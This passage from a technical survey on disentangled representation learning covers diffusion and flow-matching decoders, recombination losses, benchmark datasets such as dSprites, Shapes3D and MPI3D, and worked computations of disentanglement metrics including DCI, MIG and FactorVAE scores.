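Research since then has changed the form of the code and the decoder more than the penalty. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) replaces each continuous latent with one that takes K discrete values, and keeps FactorVAE's discriminator. For the spot, one latent could encode the column as one of 32 values and another could encode the row the same way. Quantisation rules out smooth rotations of the code, but it does not identify the factors by itself, because the scrambled table of positions also consists of two independent discrete latents.

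Other methods use a diffusion model as the decoder. An encoder turns the clean image into a small set of vectors, called tokens, and the decoder receives these along with a noisy version of the image. To remove the noise, the decoder needs information that the noise has hidden, so the encoder learns to put that information in the tokens. The decoder uses cross-attention, which lets each location in the image draw on different tokens. In a picture of a ball in a room, locations on the wall might rely on one token and locations on the ball on another. EncDiff (2024) separated factors in this way without any penalty on dependence.

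Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, found that such models also depend on the seed. They trained a small diffusion autoencoder 25 times on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered objects with six known factors. All the runs ended with similar reconstruction quality, but some improved reconstruction and disentanglement together, while others learned to reconstruct quickly and ended up less disentangled. The latter probably used the decoder's skip connections as a shortcut. These connections carry fine detail from the decoder's early layers directly to its late ones, so it can reconstruct without relying much on the tokens. Removing them improved disentanglement but made reconstruction much worse.

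SteeringDRL multiplies each skip connection by a learned gate that starts near zero, so the decoder has to use the tokens early in training. It also begins with lightly noised images and introduces heavier noise over the first 32,000 steps. With ten tokens on Shapes3D, the matched version of EncDiff had an average DCI-D of 0.828, with a standard deviation of 0.099 over ten seeds. (DCI-D has a maximum of 1 and is high when each latent helps to predict only one factor.) Reweighting the noise levels in the loss, with no other change, raised this to 0.932 ± 0.077. The complete method scored 0.926 ± 0.043, so the gates and the noise schedule made runs more consistent but did not raise the average.

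*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow-matching decoder. A pretrained network first compresses the image into an array **h**. Training then draws random noise **n**, picks a point (1 − t)**n** + t**h** on the straight line between **n** and **h**, and teaches the decoder to predict the velocity **h** − **n** from that point, the time t and the tokens. To generate an image, the decoder starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities.

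The velocity loss alone does not require different tokens to do different things. Chi and colleagues therefore divide the predicted velocity among the tokens. At each location, attention weights that sum to 1 give every token a share, and a penalty on the squared cosine between shares discourages overlap. Adding the penalty raised DCI-D from 0.637 to 0.710 on MPI3D-toy, a dataset of rendered scenes with seven factors. Replacing cross-attention with a simpler way of feeding in the tokens lowered it to 0.440, so cross-attention mattered more. Each share is the same velocity multiplied by a non-negative weight, so two shares are perpendicular only if they cover different parts of the image. The colour and shape of one object occupy the same part, so separate tokens for them would overlap and be penalised. A weak penalty, such as the weight of 0.01 that they use, is therefore safer than a strong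 one.

Flow matching can also include the latents in the generator's starting point. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li, 2026) starts each path from a vector that combines random noise with latents inferred from the image. A single network encodes clean images and predicts the velocity at earlier times. To generate without an input image, the model draws the latents from a learned prior.

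### Losses that recombine latents

If each latent holds one factor, swapping a latent between two images should produce another sensible image. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) used this as a training signal in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*. They encode two images, take each latent at random from one or the other, and decode the mixture. A prior loss uses a frozen diffusion model, trained on the same dataset, to make the mixed image more realistic. With this loss alone, the decoder could produce any plausible image regardless of the latents, so a consistency loss encodes the mixed image again and requires the result to match the mixed latents more closely than the latents of other images. Both losses update only the encoder, which prevents the decoder from learning to make poor mixtures look realistic.

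On Shapes3D, a model trained only to reconstruct had a DCI-D of 0.175. Adding the prior loss raised it to 0.224, adding the consistency loss instead raised it to 0.597, and using both gave 0.887. The rule for mixing latents was just as important. A latent for a property of the whole scene, such as wall colour, may only replace the latent in the same position, while latents for interchangeable objects may replace one another freely. Training with the object rule on Shapes3D reduced the score to 0.127, so the user needs prior knowledge of the data to choose the rule.

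These losses assume that every combination of factor values can occur. If all the hearts in a dataset are small, a code that separated shape from size would sometimes produce a mixture with a large heart, and the diffusion model would give that mixture a low probability. The prior loss would then penalise the separation the user wants.

A model can also produce realistic mixtures without separating the factors well. In *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models*, Wang, Anand and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator to distinguish mixtures from single-source images, and train the generator to make the two indistinguishable. In a synthetic test, they scrambled three two-dimensional factors with a linear map and trained another linear map on the discriminator's signal. The average squared distance of mixtures from the real data fell from 7.64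 to 4.10, close to the 3.99 for real samples. The MCC rose only from 0.60 to 0.76 over three seeds, so the latents still did not match the true factors closely.

### Current scores

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of DCI-D over repeated runs. Cars3D contains rendered cars that vary in three factors. The figures for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE come from Chi and colleagues' comparison, and those for EncDiff come from Rasal and colleagues' matched runs.

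| Method | Latents or tokens | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | not stated | 0.161 ± 0.019 | 0.611 ± 0.101 | 0.240 ± 0.051 |
| β-TCVAE | not stated | 0.140 ± 0.019 | 0.613 ± 0.114 | 0.237 ± 0.056 |
| Recombination, Jung and colleagues | not stated | 0.365 ± 0.073 | 0.837 ± 0.105 | 0.458 ± 0.052 |
| EncDiff | 20 | 0.258 ± 0.024 | 0.916 ± 0.041 | 0.670 ± 0.034 |
| SteeringDRL, Rasal and colleagues | 10 | 0.527 ± 0.112 | 0.926 ± 0.043 | 0.602 ± 0.039 |
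| SteeringDRL, Rasal and colleagues | 20 | 0.624 ± 0.071 | 0.954 ± 0.030 | 0.690 ± 0.031 |
| Flow matching, Chi and colleagues | 20 | 0.487 ± 0.034 | 0.977 ± 0.032 | 0.710 ± 0.022 |

The best recent methods now outscore the older autoencoders by much more than scores vary between seeds. On Shapes3D the gap is about 0.36, more than three times the standard deviation of the older methods. The 2019 finding that the seed can matter more than the method therefore no longer applies to the choice between these two families on these datasets. The improvement can't be credited entirely to the new objectives, because the recent methods also use larger networks and pretrained image compressors.

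The ranking of the leading methods is much less certain. Chi and colleagues list EncDiff at 0.969 on Shapes3D, whereas Rasal and colleagues measured 0.916 in their own runs. This difference of 0.053 is more than twice the gap between flow matching and SteeringDRL. The two groups also score different parts of the model. Chi and colleagues first compress high-dimensional latents with principal component analysis, while Rasal and colleagues score the individual numbers from which their encoder builds the tokens.

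Scores on another popular measure, the FactorVAE score, are already close to the maximum. It measures whether holding one factor fixed keeps one particular latent steady. Flow matching and SteeringDRL with 20 tokens both reach 1.000 on Shapes3D. On Cars3D they reach 0.980 ± 0.011 and 1.000 ± 0.001 respectively, although their DCI-D scores there are only 0.487 and 0.624. On MPI3D-toy, flow matching scores 0.931 ± 0.017, EncDiff 0.899 ± 0.024 and SteeringDRL 0.870 ± 0.021.

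Better scores still do not guarantee that later tasks need fewer labels. Chi and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison of accuracy with 100 and 10,000 labels. On Shapes3D, their method kept 89.0% of its accuracy with 100 labels, compared with 86.3% for DyGA, a diffusion method from 2025, and 77.2% for EncDiff. But EncDiff has a higher DCI-D than DyGA, 0.969 against 0.938. The same reversal occurs on MPI3D-toy, where EncDiff has the higher DCI-D but kept 70.1% of its accuracy, compared with 75.7% for DyGA. The same method still ranks first on both measures.

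### Choosing a method, its settings and a run

A diffusion or flow-matching decoder with cross-attention is the best-supported starting point for someone who has images but no labels, pairs or video. EncDiff with reweighted noise levels is a sensible first version, since that small change accounted for most of SteeringDRL's gain in average score on Shapes3D. β-TCVAE remains useful as a low-compute baseline and for models that must run on modest hardware. Recombination losses are suitable when the factors in the data combine freely and the user knows which latents are interchangeable.

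Too many latents are better than too few. With five tokens, Chi and colleagues obtained a DCI-D of 0.282 on the seven factors of MPI3D-toy. Ten tokens raised this to 0.649 and thirty to 0.757. Even Cars3D, with only three factors, improved from 0.195 with five tokens to 0.582 with thirty. However, with more tokens, one factor may spread over several of them. On MPI3D-toy, completeness, which is high when few latents suffice to predict a factor, fell from 0.609 with ten tokens to 0.573 with thirty. About twice as many tokens as expected factors is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who wants a single slider for each factor.

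Galperin and Köthe let the user decide after training how many latents to keep, depending on the task. Their model is a normalizing flow, an invertible network with as many latents as the image has values. They add a penalty during training so that different latents tend to cause perpendicular changes in the image, then rank the trained latents by how much the image varies along each one. On photographs of faces, up to 150 of their features recurred across seeds, compared with at most 16 for tuned β-VAE variants. Training with the penalty takes about two and a half times as much computation as training an ordinary flow.

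No single regularisation strength is best in every case, and the 2019 study found that good values transfer poorly between datasets. Chi and colleagues try no regularisation and several values from 0.0001 to 0.1, then keep the largest value that makes the tokens more distinct without worsening the velocity loss or the images. The same approach works for β-TCVAE, where one can raise β in steps and stop when reconstructions start to lose a property that matters, such as a small object's orientation. This rules out settings that discard information, but it cannot show which of the remaining settings separates the factors.

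The number of seeds should depend on how much results vary between runs. SteeringDRL with ten tokens had a standard deviation of 0.112 on Cars3D. An average over three runs would have a standard error of about 0.065, and over ten runs about 0.035, so three runs are too few to distinguish two methods that differ by 0.05. Ten seeds per setting is a reasonable minimum for a comparison. Someone who needs only one good model can start with five and add more if the codes disagree.

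Those repeated runs also make it possible to choose a model without labels. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan et al., 2019) proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which favours models whose latents agree across seeds. It assumes that separated codes should resemble one another more often, because there are many ways to mix factors but few ways to separate them. In tests on 5,400 models from six kinds of VAE and three datasets, UDR often ranked models more accurately than the supervised metrics did. It succeeded where reconstruction error had failed because it compares several runs instead of describing only one. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used UDR to choose a learning rate and a sparsity setting, and found that the MCC typically rose and fell with the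 UDR score.

Agreement between runs does not prove that a code is correct, so it is practical to discard runs with poor reconstructions, rank the rest by UDR, and then inspect the best few by changing one latent at a time. Kim and Mnih consider such inspection useful for spotting failures but too subjective for ranking methods. If the budget allows any labelling, a few hundred images with known factors are best used to choose between these last candidates.

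## Choosing test data with known factors

Scoring a model requires images with known factor values. Photographs rarely come with these values, so most studies use datasets in which a program or a robot set every factor. Studies use four of these datasets most often.

| Dataset | Factors, with the number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
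| Cars3D | car model 183, camera elevation 4, rotation 24 | 17,568 |
| Shapes3D | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | object colour 6, object shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two joint angles 40 each | 1,036,800 in each version |

Each image in dSprites shows a white square, ellipse or heart. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) call the dataset a "unit test". It works well as one, especially for position, but is less suitable for orientation. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn, so no encoder can reliably recover their angle from the image.

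Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) shows one object in a coloured room. It is convenient for debugging and comparison with published results. But the wall and floor always occupy roughly the same parts of the image and the object always stands in the centre, so a few fixed pixels are enough to determine the wall's hue. The best methods already score above 0.95 on DCI-D, which leaves little room to rank them.

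Cars3D is harder, partly because it has only 96 images of each car. Its largest factor, the car model, is also unordered and combines body shape and size, which a user might want to separate.

MPI3D is the only one of the four with real photographs. For *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues (2019) built a closed platform in which a robot arm held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. They chose the arm's movements so that an object's axis of symmetry never lined up with a joint, which avoids the problem with the squares in dSprites. They also rendered two versions of the same scenes, one simple and one almost indistinguishable from the photographs.

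Researchers can use these three versions to test whether results from simulation carry over to reality. Codes learned in simulation mostly do not carry over. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020), an encoder trained on the realistic renderings had a FactorVAE score of 0.954 on them but 0.488 on the photographs. Choices of method and settings transfer better. Gondal and colleagues found that the best model in the realistic simulation beat a randomly chosen one on real images 72% of the time, and the best model in the simple simulation did so 78% of the time. Both figures are well above the 54.9% from the study of 12,000 models, so a crude simulation of the scene being studied may be a better guide to settings than an unrelated benchmark.

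Schott and colleagues made CelebGlow, a dataset of face images, by changing attributes such as age, smile and hair colour in the latent space of a pretrained generator. It contains every combination of the attributes, but its labels are only as accurate as the generator's separation of them.

### When neighbouring images look alike

VAEs may do well on most standard datasets mainly because images with neighbouring factor values also have similar pixels, rather than because of the VAEs' penalties. The decoder works from a random draw, so it sometimes reconstructs the wrong image when the encoder's distributions for two images overlap. This mistake adds least to the reconstruction loss when the two images have similar pixels. Michlo, Klein and James (2022) argue in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* that training therefore places images with similar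 pixels close together in the code. In those datasets, this also puts the images in order of their factor values.

In the spot images, the squared pixel difference between two spots d columns apart is proportional to 1 − exp(−d²/8σ²). With σ = 1, it is 12% of its maximum at one column, 39% at two and 86% at four, then hardly grows, so it mainly distinguishes short distances. If the spot were a single bright pixel, all pairs of positions would be equally different, and pixel differences would not reveal their order. Michlo and colleagues built a dataset with this property, and leading VAE methods failed to disentangle it until the researchers changed the reconstruction loss. They also found that pixel differences in Cars3D do not match differences in the factors, which may explain the lower scores on that dataset.

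Pixel similarity between images explains why a code puts a factor's values in order, but not why each factor lines up with one axis, since rotating a code preserves its distances. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, found that the factors in standard datasets happen to vary along directions that VAEs tend to align with their latent axes. They altered every image slightly to hide this pattern while leaving the factors intact. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a non-variational method did as well as before. Anyone planning to use a VAE on new data should therefore test it on at least one dataset where images with neighbouring factor values do not overlap.

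### What a full grid assumes

A dataset that contains every combination of factor values once makes the factors exactly independent. This suits methods that penalise dependence and makes scores easy to interpret, but few natural datasets are like this. Such a dataset also requires every combination to be possible. Any floor hue can appear with any wall hue, but a cup cannot be full to the brim while lying on its side.

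A full grid also reduces continuous factors to a few values. Since every extra factor multiplies the number of images, designers compensate with coarse steps. Scale in dSprites has only six values: 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1. Suppose a latent encodes scale s as

c = s + 0.2 sin(20πs).

The sine is zero at all six values, so c equals s and every score would be the same as for a perfect code. Between those scales, the code can give a larger shape a smaller value. A shape of scale 0.525 gets 0.725, for example, while one of scale 0.575 gets 0.375. No test on dSprites could detect this, because the dataset contains no images at those intermediate scales.

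Factors with many steps are the safest for testing continuity. The joint angles in MPI3D work well because neighbouring values are only about 4.5 degrees apart. In dSprites, orientation has the most steps, but the symmetry of the squares and ellipses makes it unreliable, so position is the better choice. Matthey and colleagues chose the smallest steps for dSprites that still changed the pixels, and a smaller movement may change nothing in a purely black-and-white image. Grey-scale images like the spots avoid this limit, so Liang and colleagues could use steps of a tenth of a pixel.

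The type of factor also matters. Tonnaer points out that shape is categorical, while orientation in dSprites and the hues in Shapes3D are cyclic. Interpolating between a square and a heart makes no sense, and a continuity test that requires one latent to rise steadily would wrongly penalise a code that represents hue as a circle.

### Training on correlated factors

Real factors are often correlated. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, yet a user may want to change one without the other. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models to study such cases in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They correlated one pair of factors in each of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. After rescaling both factors to run from 0 to 1, they drew the pair (a, b) with probability proportional to exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²). When σ is 0.2, a pair with the lowest value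 of one factor and the highest of the other is about 270,000 times rarer than a pair of equal values. When σ is 0.7, it is only 2.8 times rarer.

The training objective of an ordinary VAE favours mixing correlated factors, because its prior treats the latents as independent. A code with one latent per factor inherits the correlation, so it cannot match that prior. The sum and difference of two factors with equal variance are uncorrelated, and if the factors are Gaussian, rescaling the sum and difference makes them match the prior exactly. This rotated code fits only as well as the true code when the Gaussian factors are independent, but fits better when they are correlated. Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that if the factors are dependent and the prior treats the latents as independent, only a code that mixes the factors can reach the best possible likelihood.

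The six VAE methods from the 2019 study behaved as this predicts when the correlation was strong. In Shapes3D with σ = 0.2, one latent typically followed the line along which object size and viewing angle rose together, and another followed deviations from that line. The entanglement score for this pair, which measures how hard the two factors are to separate, was 0.38, compared with 0.08 without correlation. The increase was much smaller for the correlated pairs in dSprites (from 0.11 to 0.17) and MPI3D (from 0.16 to 0.20). The problem did not show up in standard scores computed over all the factors, so each correlated pair is worth checking separately.

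A small amount of supervision undid most of the mixing. Fitting a linear regression from the two mixed latents to the two factors, using labels for 100 images, lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. This method requires factors with a natural order and a correlation confined to two latents. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked even better and often gave a perfect DCI score, even though the factors were also correlated in those pairs.

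More recent methods may be less sensitive to correlated factors because they do not penalise dependence. Jung and colleagues tested their recombination losses on Shapes3D with one, two or three correlated pairs. DCI-D was 0.837 without correlation and 0.798 to 0.806 with it, a drop well within the variation between seeds. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the strength of the correlation is unclear. They describe it both as a correlation of 0.1, which would be weak, and as σ = 0.1, which would be very strong in Träuble and colleagues' formula. They also report only scores over all the factors, so one badly mixed pair could go unnoticed.

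*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) has a useful test design. In its training images, a two-valued attribute takes one value 10% or 90% of the time, depending on the image's group. One test set keeps this correlation, another removes it and a third reverses it. A model that uses one attribute to guess the other will do well on the correlated set and worst on the reversed one. The uncorrelated set is the best basis for the main score, because Joshi and colleagues found that correlation can distort the scores themselves.

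### Video, sound and simulated physics

Still images cannot test factors that unfold over time, such as how a person walks. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, assembled six datasets for this purpose, each with several factors. Four contain short videos. In one, Sprites, cartoon characters have nine movements and four appearance features with six values each. The fifth dataset contains synthesised melodies that vary in instrument, key, scale, rhythm and the direction of two chords. The sixth contains daily air-quality records from Beijing, labelled by station, year, month, day and season. Because the date determines the season, these labels cannot all vary independently, and even an ideal code could not set month and season separately.

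Their main test checks whether a user can control each factor. They first identify which latents belong to which factor, for example by training classifiers on the code. They then freeze the latents for one factor, randomly replace the others and decode the result. A separate classifier, or a vision-language model that answers questions about images, identifies the factors in the output. Ideally, the frozen factor always matches its original value, and the other factors match theirs no more often than chance. In Sprites, freezing hair should preserve the hair while the clothes, body and movement change.

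Summarising this test in one number is awkward. With five factors, there are five results for preserving the frozen factor and twenty for changing another one, so the second kind can dominate an average. The results are also on different scales. Chance accuracy is 50% for a factor with two values, so a result can exceed chance by at most 50 percentage points, compared with 96 for a factor with 28 values. Barami and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest rescaling the results and averaging the two kinds separately, but publishing the full table of results is safer.

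The strongest model, an autoencoder that uses a separate linear map to describe how each sequence changes, averaged 0.96 on the videos made from Shapes3D, 0.55 on the melodies and 0.42 on the air-quality data. An ordinary VAE also scored 0.42 on the air-quality data. The air-quality scores can't be compared directly with the others because they exclude the swap tests, on which most models do well. These tests were left out because swapping months or stations is hard to interpret. On real videos of talking faces, the best model produced blurry results, and swapping a person's sex also changed the background.

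The factors in *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) influence one another through known rules. For example, a ball's speed determines how far it climbs a slope. The dataset has 24 scenes covering people in rooms, simple physics, robot arms and traffic, with between 3 and about 100 variables per scene. Users can change the simulator's rules, so they can test a method both when its assumptions hold and when they fail.

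On three image-based physics scenes, a supervised model reached an average MCC of 0.99, which shows that the images contain enough information to recover the factors. The best method without factor labels reached only 0.58. Its average R² was 0.91, so its code contained most of the information but spread it across the wrong latents. This method relies on differences between groups of images, and its theory requires more groups than the scenes provided. When Chen and colleagues generated a new scene with enough groups, the method's MCC rose clearly. An ordinary benchmark could not have shown whether the method or the data caused the low score. On two video scenes, iVAE reached only 0.19, far below the 0.95 it reached on artificial data.

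### Building a test set

A custom test set starts with a list of the factors a user would want to read or control. For pictures of a cup, these might include its position, size, colour and rotation. Changing any factor must visibly change the image. A plain cup without a handle looks the same from every side, so the designer should leave out rotation or give the cup a pattern. No two factors must have the same effect. Against a blank background, a small cup nearby looks much like a large one far away, so the designer should vary only size or only distance, or add something that reveals the distance.

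The next step is to check every pair of factors by rendering the four combinations of their extreme values. If a large cup at the edge leaves the frame, the range of positions needs to be smaller. If one factor determines another, as date determines season, the dataset should keep only one of them or treat both as a single factor with several latents. Some real correlations are worth keeping in the training data, but the test data should then include versions without the correlation and with it reversed.

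The step size depends on the question. For ordinary scores, drawing each factor at random from its full range is enough, and no grid is needed. In Joshi and colleagues' simulations with five factors, MCC usually stabilised with about 100 samples and DCI-D with about 500. A continuity test needs much finer steps, but only along one factor at a time. With four factors, a full grid of 200 values per factor would take 1.6 billion images, whereas 500 lines of 200 steps, each varying one factor and fixing the others at random values, take 100,000. The steps should be irregularly spaced, because the faulty code above is also exactly right halfway between the dSprites scales, and a test using only those midpoints would miss the error.

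Researchers should choose which combinations or values to withhold before training any models. A band of values withheld to test interpolation should be wide enough that the images in its middle do not overlap much with the training images. If training leaves out only column 16, the spots at columns 15 and 17 already cover most of the same pixels as a spot at column 16. If it leaves out columns 13 to 19, a spot at column 16 is four columns from the nearest training example, and the pixel difference is 86% of its maximum. Using a separate set of labelled images to choose between models keeps the withheld images unused until the final test.

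## Computing the scores

An encoder turns each image in a labelled test set into a code, and a score summarises how the codes relate to the factor values. The common scores measure different things, so a code can do well on one and badly on another. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three properties that a score may measure.

Modularity means that each latent varies with at most one factor, which is disentanglement in the strict sense. Compactness means that each factor is encoded in only one latent. Explicitness means that a predictor, preferably a simple one, can recover the factors from the whole code. Other papers call these properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

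For the spot images, the code (x, x, y) is modular but not compact, because x occupies two latents. A single latent equal to 32x + y, with x and y running from 0 to 31, is compact but not modular, because one number stores both coordinates. The code (x + y, x − y) is neither modular nor compact, but it is explicit, because half the sum of the two latents is x and half their difference is y.

The BetaVAE, FactorVAE and modularity scores are meant to measure the first property, and the mutual information gap (MIG) and SAP score are meant to measure the second. R² measures the third. DCI and InfoMEC each include a separate score for each property. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether every factor has its own latent that follows it closely. The formulas below use d factors, z₁ to z_d, and m latents, c₁ to c_m.

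### Scores that hold one factor fixed

If a group of images share the same column, a latent for the column should stay constant while the other latents vary. The BetaVAE score, introduced with β-VAE, tests whether a classifier can tell from the latents which factor stayed fixed. Locatello and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. Pick a factor at random, and a random value for it.
2. Draw two batches of 64 images that all have this value, letting the other factors vary.
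3. Encode the images, pair them across the two batches, and take the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair, latent by latent.
4. Average over the 64 pairs. The result is one vector of m numbers, labelled with the factor that stayed fixed.
5. Make 10,000 such vectors to train a linear classifier and 5,000 to test it. The score is the accuracy on the test vectors.

For the code (x, y), fixing the column gives a vector of about (0, 10.7), because two random rows out of 32 are 10.7 apart on average. Fixing the row gives about (10.7, 0), so the classifier can easily tell the two apart. However, the classifier can combine several latents, so a code can score well even if its latents mix factors. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code for eight factors in which every latent was an equal mixture of two factors. It still had a perfect BetaVAE score, because fixing each factor reduced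 the average difference in a different pair of latents.

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score uses only the single steadiest latent.

1. Measure each latent's variance over 10,000 random images, and discard latents whose variance is below 0.05.
2. Draw 64 images that share a random value of one random factor.
3. Compute each remaining latent's variance within this batch, divide it by that latent's overall variance, and record the latent with the lowest ratio.
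4. Repeat for 10,000 batches, then assign each latent to the factor that was fixed most often when that latent was the steadiest.
5. Draw 5,000 new batches. The score is the share in which the steadiest latent belongs to the factor that was fixed.

Suppose one latent varied least in 900 batches with a fixed column and 100 batches with a fixed row. It would be assigned to the column, and that assignment would be right for about 90% of new batches in which it varied least.

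Random guessing scores 1/d on both tests, which is 0.5 with two factors and 0.17 with six. To compare datasets with different numbers of factors, one can subtract 1/d from the score and divide by 1 − 1/d, so that random guessing scores 0. Computing either score also requires many images that share a factor value. A renderer can supply these, but a collection of labelled photographs may not contain enough.

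### The gap between the best two latents

Mutual information measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. For a factor and a latent,

I(zᵢ; cⱼ) = H(zᵢ) − H(zᵢ | cⱼ),

where H(zᵢ) is the factor's entropy, and H(zᵢ | cⱼ) is the uncertainty that remains once the latent is known. The MIG of a factor is

MIGᵢ = (I₁ − I₂) / H(zᵢ),

where I₁ and I₂ are the largest and second-largest amounts of information that any latent carries about zᵢ. The final score is the average over factors. If x has 32 equally likely values, its entropy is 5 bits. If the best latent carries 4 bits about x and the next best carries 1 bit, the MIG of x is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

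Mutual information is difficult to estimate when latents are continuous. Locatello and colleagues encode 10,000 images and divide the range of each latent into 20 bins. Equal-width bins can make the estimate very inaccurate when a latent is a strongly nonlinear function of its factor. If the latent is eˣ, with x from 1 to 32, the largest values stretch the range so much that 29 of the 32 values of x fall into the lowest bin. The estimate is then about 0.6 bits instead of 5, and the MIG of x is at most 0.12 even though the latent determines x exactly. Bins that each hold the same number of images avoid this error.

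*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) avoids bins for continuous latents by using an estimator based on the distance between each point and its nearest neighbours. The scores hardly changed with the number of neighbours, whereas the choice of bins had a drastic effect.

The SAP score, from the paper that introduced DIP-VAE, uses prediction instead of mutual information. Computing it involves fitting a model to predict each factor from each latent alone. The model is a linear regression scored by R² if the factor is continuous, and a classifier scored by accuracy if it is categorical. SAP is the difference between the two highest scores for each factor, averaged over factors. If the best latent explains 81% of the variance of x and the next best explains 9%, the difference for x is 0.72. Locatello and colleagues instead treat every factor as categorical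 and use a linear classifier, so SAP values from different papers may not be comparable.

MIG and SAP compare latents for one factor at a time, so neither penalises storing two factors in the same latent. With exact mutual information, the latent 32x + y has a MIG of 1 for both coordinates if all the other latents are inactive. A variant called MIG-sup compares factors for one latent at a time. It divides the latent's mutual information with each factor by that factor's entropy, then subtracts the second-largest value from the largest. For 32x + y the result is 0.

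### The three DCI scores

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced DCI in 2018. For each factor i, one trains a predictor that takes all the latents as input, then measures how important each latent j was to the prediction, written Rᵢⱼ. With lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, Rᵢⱼ is the size of the latent's weight. With a forest of decision trees, Rᵢⱼ is how much the splits on that latent improved the predictions.

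For disentanglement (DCI-D), the importances of each latent become proportions pᵢⱼ that sum to 1 over the factors. The score of latent j is

Dⱼ = 1 + (Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ) / log d.

A latent's score is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by each latent's share of the total importance in the matrix.

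Completeness uses the same matrix the other way round. The importances for each factor become proportions qᵢⱼ that sum to 1 over the latents, and the score of factor i is

Cᵢ = 1 + (Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ) / log m.

Overall completeness is the plain average over factors.

The table works through a code with three latents and two factors.

| | Importance for x | Importance for y | Disentanglement | Weight |
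|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Latent 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.57 | 0.68 | | |

Latent 1 has proportions of 0.9 and 0.1, whose entropy is 0.47 bits out of a possible 1, so its score is 0.53. Latent 2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a score of 0.28. Each has half the total importance, so DCI-D is the average of the two scores, 0.40. For the completeness of x, the importances 0.9, 0.2 and 0 are divided by their sum to give 0.82, 0.18 and 0. Their entropy is 43% of the maximum for three latents, so the completeness of x is 0.57. The same steps give 0.68 for y, and the average completeness is 0.63.

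The scale is strict. With two factors, a latent with 90% of its importance on one factor scores only 0.53, and it needs 99% to reach 0.92. Published values also depend on how many factors and latents are counted. If the dataset had six factors, the same 90 to 10 split would score 0.82, because the maximum entropy would be higher. Removing the inactive third latent before computing completeness would lower the values for x and y from 0.57 and 0.68 to 0.32 and 0.50, without any change to the code.

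Informativeness is how well the predictors perform on new images, and papers measure it differently. Hsu and colleagues use accuracy. Carbonneau and colleagues scale each factor to run from 0 to 1 and use 1 − 6 × (mean squared error), because two unrelated uniform values in that range have an average squared difference of 1/6.

The choice of predictor matters more for DCI than for any other score here. Lasso can't model a curved relation, and if a code stores a factor twice, lasso may use one copy and ignore the other, which makes completeness look perfect. Trees avoid both problems but need tuning. Hsu and colleagues found DCI highly sensitive to the maximum depth of the trees, and easy to overestimate without tuning the depth for accurate predictions. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that trees that overfit make disentanglement and completeness look too low. Choosing the depth by accuracy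 on held-out images guards against both errors. Partly because of this tuning, DCI with random forests was by far the slowest score in Carbonneau and colleagues' comparison, but they still rate it the best all-round choice.

### Modularity and InfoMEC

The modularity score of Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer (2018) starts from the same table of mutual information as MIG. For each latent, let M be the information it carries about its best factor. Its score is

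1 − Σ I(zᵢ; cⱼ)² / [(d − 1)M²],

where the sum runs over the other factors. The final score is the average over latents.

InfoMEC, from Hsu and colleagues, consists of InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness. It first divides each I(zᵢ; cⱼ) by H(zᵢ), so that every entry is the fraction of a factor's entropy that the latent removes. It then discards inactive latents, which for continuous codes means those whose range is less than a twentieth of the widest latent's range. For each remaining latent, it divides the largest entry by the sum of that latent's entries. If r is the average of these ratios,

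InfoM = (r − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

InfoC applies the same formula to each factor's entries across the latents, with the number of active latents in place of d. InfoE fits a linear regression from the whole code to each continuous factor, or a logistic regression for each discrete one, and measures how much the regression reduces the prediction loss compared with a constant guess. For continuous factors, that reduction equals R².

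A score can depend as much on the rule for condensing a table into one number as on the table itself. Suppose factors x and y each have 5 bits of entropy. Latent 1 carries 4 bits about x and 0.5 bits about y, and latent 2 carries 1 bit about x and 4 bits about y. The modularity score of this code is 0.96, because squaring the entries makes the smaller ones count for very little. InfoM is 0.69, and the DCI-D formula, applied to these bits instead of importances, gives 0.38. All three are meant to measure whether each latent follows one factor, but their scales differ, so a modularity score of 0.96 is no evidence that a code is better than one with a DCI-D of 0.8.

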